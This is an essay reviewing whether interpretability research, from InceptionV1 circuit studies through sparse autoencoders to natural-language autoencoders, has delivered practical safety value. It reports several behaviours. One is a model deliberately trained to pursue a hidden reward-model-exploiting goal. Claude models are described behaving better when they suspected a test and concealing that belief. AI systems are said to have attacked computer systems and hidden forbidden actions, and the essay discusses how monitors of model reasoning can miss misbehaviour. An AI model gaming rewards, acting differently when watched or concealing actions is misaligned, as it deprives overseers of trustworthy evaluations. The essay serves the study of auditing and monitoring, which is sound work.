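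Olah's next hope was that engineers would improve models deliberately, by understanding why they work, instead of by trial and error. The best example Olah could offer in 2019 was an article that traced checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images to the way some networks enlarge images, and suggested a fix. This was an engineering success, but it came from analyzing a network's design, not from tracing learned circuits.

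Olah described a best outcome and two fallbacks in the 80,000 Hours interview two years later. At best, people would understand a powerful AI system completely and be confident that nothing unsafe was happening inside it. If that proved too hard, they might understand one part well enough to tell whether the system was being manipulative. If that failed too, they might still catch some problems some of the time, which would also give society a sense of how common such problems were.

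*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) returned to the most ambitious version of the practical payoff. The team's "north star" was being able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot establish such a claim, because it measures average behavior on a sample of inputs and "never" covers every input. Olah suggested that a complete list of a model's features might give researchers something finite to check. This would require solving both superposition and the problem of scale, and Olah gave it "a significant chance of not working".

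Casper had already doubted that interpretability would get far with guarantees of this kind, because tiny changes to an input can make networks behave in completely unexpected ways. The fragility of the curve detectors supports this doubt.

| Date | Source | Hope | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Hubinger, on Olah's views | Audit models before release | None |
| 2019 | Hubinger, on Olah's views | Design models deliberately | None |
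| 2021 | 80,000 Hours | Full understanding, or at least catching some problems | None |
| 2023 | Olah | Show that a model will never lie | None |
| 2025 | Amodei | Reliably detect most problems in models | 2027 |

Hubinger's post gave a timeframe only for impressive research results, which Olah expected to be fairly easy to achieve "over the next few years". The practical hopes had no dates, so no particular year could prove them wrong. The exception in the table is from April 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

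A promise of practical benefits can become less credible as years pass without any, even if it had no deadline. Suppose someone thinks a line of research has a 50 percent chance of never producing a practical benefit, and otherwise a 10 percent chance of producing one each year. After five years without one, the probability that it ever will falls from 50 percent to 0.5 × 0.9⁵ / (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5), or about 37 percent.

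According to Hubinger, Olah also predicted that networks would become easier to understand as they improved, until they reached roughly human-level performance and began to use concepts alien to people. The evidence is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the newer vision models they tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, but Cammarata reports that architectural improvements made late layers much more readable. Engineers had made those changes to help deep layers learn, so readability was a side effect. Olah had hoped for the reverse, that understanding networks would lead to better designs.

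### From puzzling neurons to sparse autoencoders

The main route from the Circuits thread to practical tools began with the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, which the group tried to explain by superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition could occur at all. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The networks stored only the most important features when many were active at once, but stored more features than h had numbers when features were rarely active.

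A network can store five features in two numbers by pointing them toward the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring features are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature with strength 1 adds cos 72°, or about 0.31, to each neighbor's reading. Adding a constant of −0.31 to every reading cancels this, and ReLU removes the negative readings for the two features farther away. The constant also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69, which larger weights can correct. If two features are active together, the readings can be wrong, so the scheme works best when features are rarely active.

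By then, most of the work had moved from vision to language. In December 2021, Olah's new team at Anthropic published a mathematical framework for transformers in its Transformer Circuits Thread. In June 2022, it added a study in which a different activation function increased the share of neurons that seemed to match concepts people understand. However, changing how models work is an expensive way to make them readable, and it doesn't help with models that already exist.

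Sparse autoencoders offered a way to separate the features of an existing model. Sharkey and two colleagues published early tests in December 2022. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* included a note on attacking superposition with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Olah was one of its authors. That October, Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and by May 2024 they had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

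The vision case studies supplied the problem and a picture of what a solution should look like, with clean features connected into circuits, but the method was much older. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used sparse coding to break photographs down into simple patterns, only a few of which are needed for any one picture. The patterns looked like the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly. Neuroscientists had also seen neurons with mixed responses long before the Circuits thread. Researchers might therefore have arrived at sparse autoencoders without the thread, though perhaps later.

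Cammarata now argues, in a recent essay, that superposition was "the wrong explanation for InceptionV1". If so, one of the main practical contributions of the case studies began with a misreading of them. The toy models still show that superposition can happen, so sparse autoencoders could be useful for language models even if InceptionV1 did not need them. Nanda was unconvinced by the essay's broader argument and, according to IBTimes UK, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

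### An auditing game with a language model

In January 2025, Casper joined Nanda, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and many others in writing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They agreed that researchers still had to solve many problems before much of the practical benefit could arrive. A few months later, Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic published a test similar to the one Olah's team had used in 2019.

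In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden goal. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers trained their chatbot on invented documents describing 52 flaws in this scoring, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The chatbot also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from the reward model.

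Four teams investigated the chatbot without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data discovered the hidden goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with it and failed to find the goal. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to make the chatbot reveal the goal, and searches of the training data. A sparse autoencoder lets an investigator find a suspicious feature and then look up the training documents that activate it most strongly.

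This is a practical success for auditing, but it is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. An investigator who can search the training documents might find the invented flaws without looking inside the chatbot. The 2019 game would have separated the two contributions better, because its auditor could use only interpretability tools. The sample was also small, with four teams and one model.

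### When simple methods won

Other researchers compared sparse autoencoders directly with simpler methods, as Casper had asked. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced AxBench, which uses two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 to test detection and steering. Detection means recognizing whether a text involves a certain concept, and steering means changing a model's internal activity so that it writes about the concept.

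The strongest detector was simple. The researchers took the model's average activity on texts that involve the concept and subtracted its average activity on texts that do not. The result is a direction d, and a new text with activity x gets the score d · x. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1, this method averaged 0.94, compared with 0.70 for sparse autoencoders.

For steering, another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it involved the concept, whether it followed the user's instructions and whether it read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any grade is low and zero if any grade is zero. A model that only repeats the concept therefore scores poorly. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.17 on average, while asking the model in words to include the concept scored 0.89.

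Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests in ways absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests.

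Detectors built from autoencoder features did worse. A single feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These are poor results for a tool meant to find a model's real concepts. A detector built on those concepts should have handled unfamiliar requests especially well, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. One explanation is that an autoencoder reproduces a model's activity imperfectly, and the part it loses can contain useful information. The simpler methods also had an advantage because the researchers gave them labeled examples of exactly what to look for.

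Later work narrowed part of the gap. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in 2025 that many features describe a model's input but have little effect on its output. When they removed those features, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labeled examples. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) proposes using sparse autoencoders when researchers don't yet know what to look for. If they already know the concept, they can label examples and train a probe. Otherwise they have nothing to label, but a list of features may suggest where to start.

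This would reconcile the negative results with the successful audit, where nobody knew the hidden goal in advance. But a tool that only suggests possibilities needs other methods to confirm them, and other tools can suggest possibilities too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the mood had changed by 2024 and 2025. Attempts to use the features, for example as lie detectors, had generally failed to beat simpler methods.

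### Looking inside models before release

The most persuasive practical uses have come from checking commercial models before release. These checks can mislead if a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Researchers found internal representations connected with this suspicion and suppressed them. Claude then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on suspecting a test.

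Ordinary testing could not easily have shown this. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names the study among the examples that influenced his team's change of direction. The study also shows how little reverse engineering a useful result can require. The researchers had to find a representation and weaken it, but they didn't have to explain how Claude computed it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a more recent tool that makes the search easier. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, learns to turn the model's internal activity x into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, learns to turn that description back into numbers, x̂. Training rewards both copies for making x̂ close to x. Because the reconstructor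 sees only the description, the verbalizer has to put information about x into words.

This training doesn't directly reward the verbalizer for being truthful or easy to understand. A description could include a false detail and still help the reconstructor. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. The descriptions could reveal, for example, what the model had inferred about a user's occupation.

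The researchers used the tool in their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They confirmed their findings with independent methods. They also tested the tool on an automated version of the auditing game, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without the training data. This improves on the 2025 game, where every successful team had the data.

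The tool also goes a long way toward meeting Casper's demand for automation, since a computer now proposes what a pattern of activity might mean. But it draws little on circuit research. A description shows what information is present at one point in the model, not how earlier parts computed it or how later parts will use it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the company learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, but that their results "don't speak for themselves" because people still have to interpret them.

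Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16, 2026 with four outside groups that will assess its models. One of them, Goodfire, where Cammarata works, will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to analyze the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. The agreement shows demand for the work, but it is too recent to have produced results.

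### Pragmatic or ambitious?

The mixed results led to an open disagreement about strategy. On December 1, 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explained why their team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. They proposed choosing problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and that interpretability researchers are especially well placed to solve. They also advised trying simple methods before complicated ones.

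The pragmatic approach still allows research driven by curiosity. Nanda and colleagues recommended setting a time limit on exploration and then testing the results on a concrete task. By this standard, the months of work on curve detectors would have needed an earlier check on whether the knowledge was useful.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on sparse transformers, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that full understanding was still worth pursuing because it can distinguish between explanations that look the same from outside. For example, an honest model and one pretending to be honest may give identical answers. Gao compared this to debugging, where a programmer can print a few values and guess at the cause of an error, or use a debugger to watch the program run and discover several false assumptions at once.

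Gao also thought researchers had good ways to measure progress in ambitious research. They can check whether their circuits are getting smaller while still reproducing a model's behavior. This answers the worry that basic research has no feedback, but smaller circuits are a sign of better understanding rather than usefulness.

The disagreement is partly about time. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years have good reason to prefer methods that work now, while those who expect today's methods to fail on future systems have more reason to invest in understanding. Olah had argued in *Interpretability Dreams* that researchers in a young field would probably learn more by following their curiosity and sense of beauty than by working backward from safety goals.

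### Anthropic changes its priorities

In December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind announced its change of direction, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change too. Lindsey said that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. The team will continue some basic research on how models think and how training shapes their behavior in new situations, alongside work meant to produce practical results within 18 months.

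Lindsey gave two practical reasons for the urgency. First, AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Second, developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

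Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools in production, but Lindsey's team warns that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful alongside others. Suppose that reading a model's written reasoning misses 20 percent of its misbehavior and an internal monitor misses 50 percent. If their failures are independent, together they miss 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5). If models later reveal less in writing and reading their reasoning misses 60 percent, the two together miss 30 percent. The internal monitor would then have to miss no more than about 17 percent to bring the combined rate back to 10 percent. The two methods may also tend to miss the same cases, which would make the combination weaker than calculated here.

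Defenders of the early work can point out that a company now uses interpretability to protect people from its own models. Olah helped start both the Circuits thread and Anthropic's interpretability research. The hope of catching some problems some of the time has come true. On this view, the case studies attracted people to the field and gave them questions to work on, and the benefits took several years to appear.

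Critics can cite the same announcement, because the tools that went into production do not require anyone to understand a circuit, and the team turned toward them after finding full understanding difficult. Researchers achieved practical value once they pursued it directly, much as Casper had recommended.

The two sides are partly making claims about different things. There is now good evidence that looking inside models can be useful, but much weaker evidence that this required the detailed study of InceptionV1. The case studies' most traceable contribution was to work on superposition, which led to sparse autoencoders. These did worse than simple methods on several tasks and have been partly replaced by methods that translate model internals into text. The case studies may well have had a larger influence on people and ideas, but this can't be tested because we don't know how the field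 would have developed without them.

Amodei's target of a tool that reliably detects most problems in models by 2027 is a clearer test of what comes next. Such a tool would be a strong candidate for a primary line of defense, and Lindsey's warning came less than a month before 2027 began.
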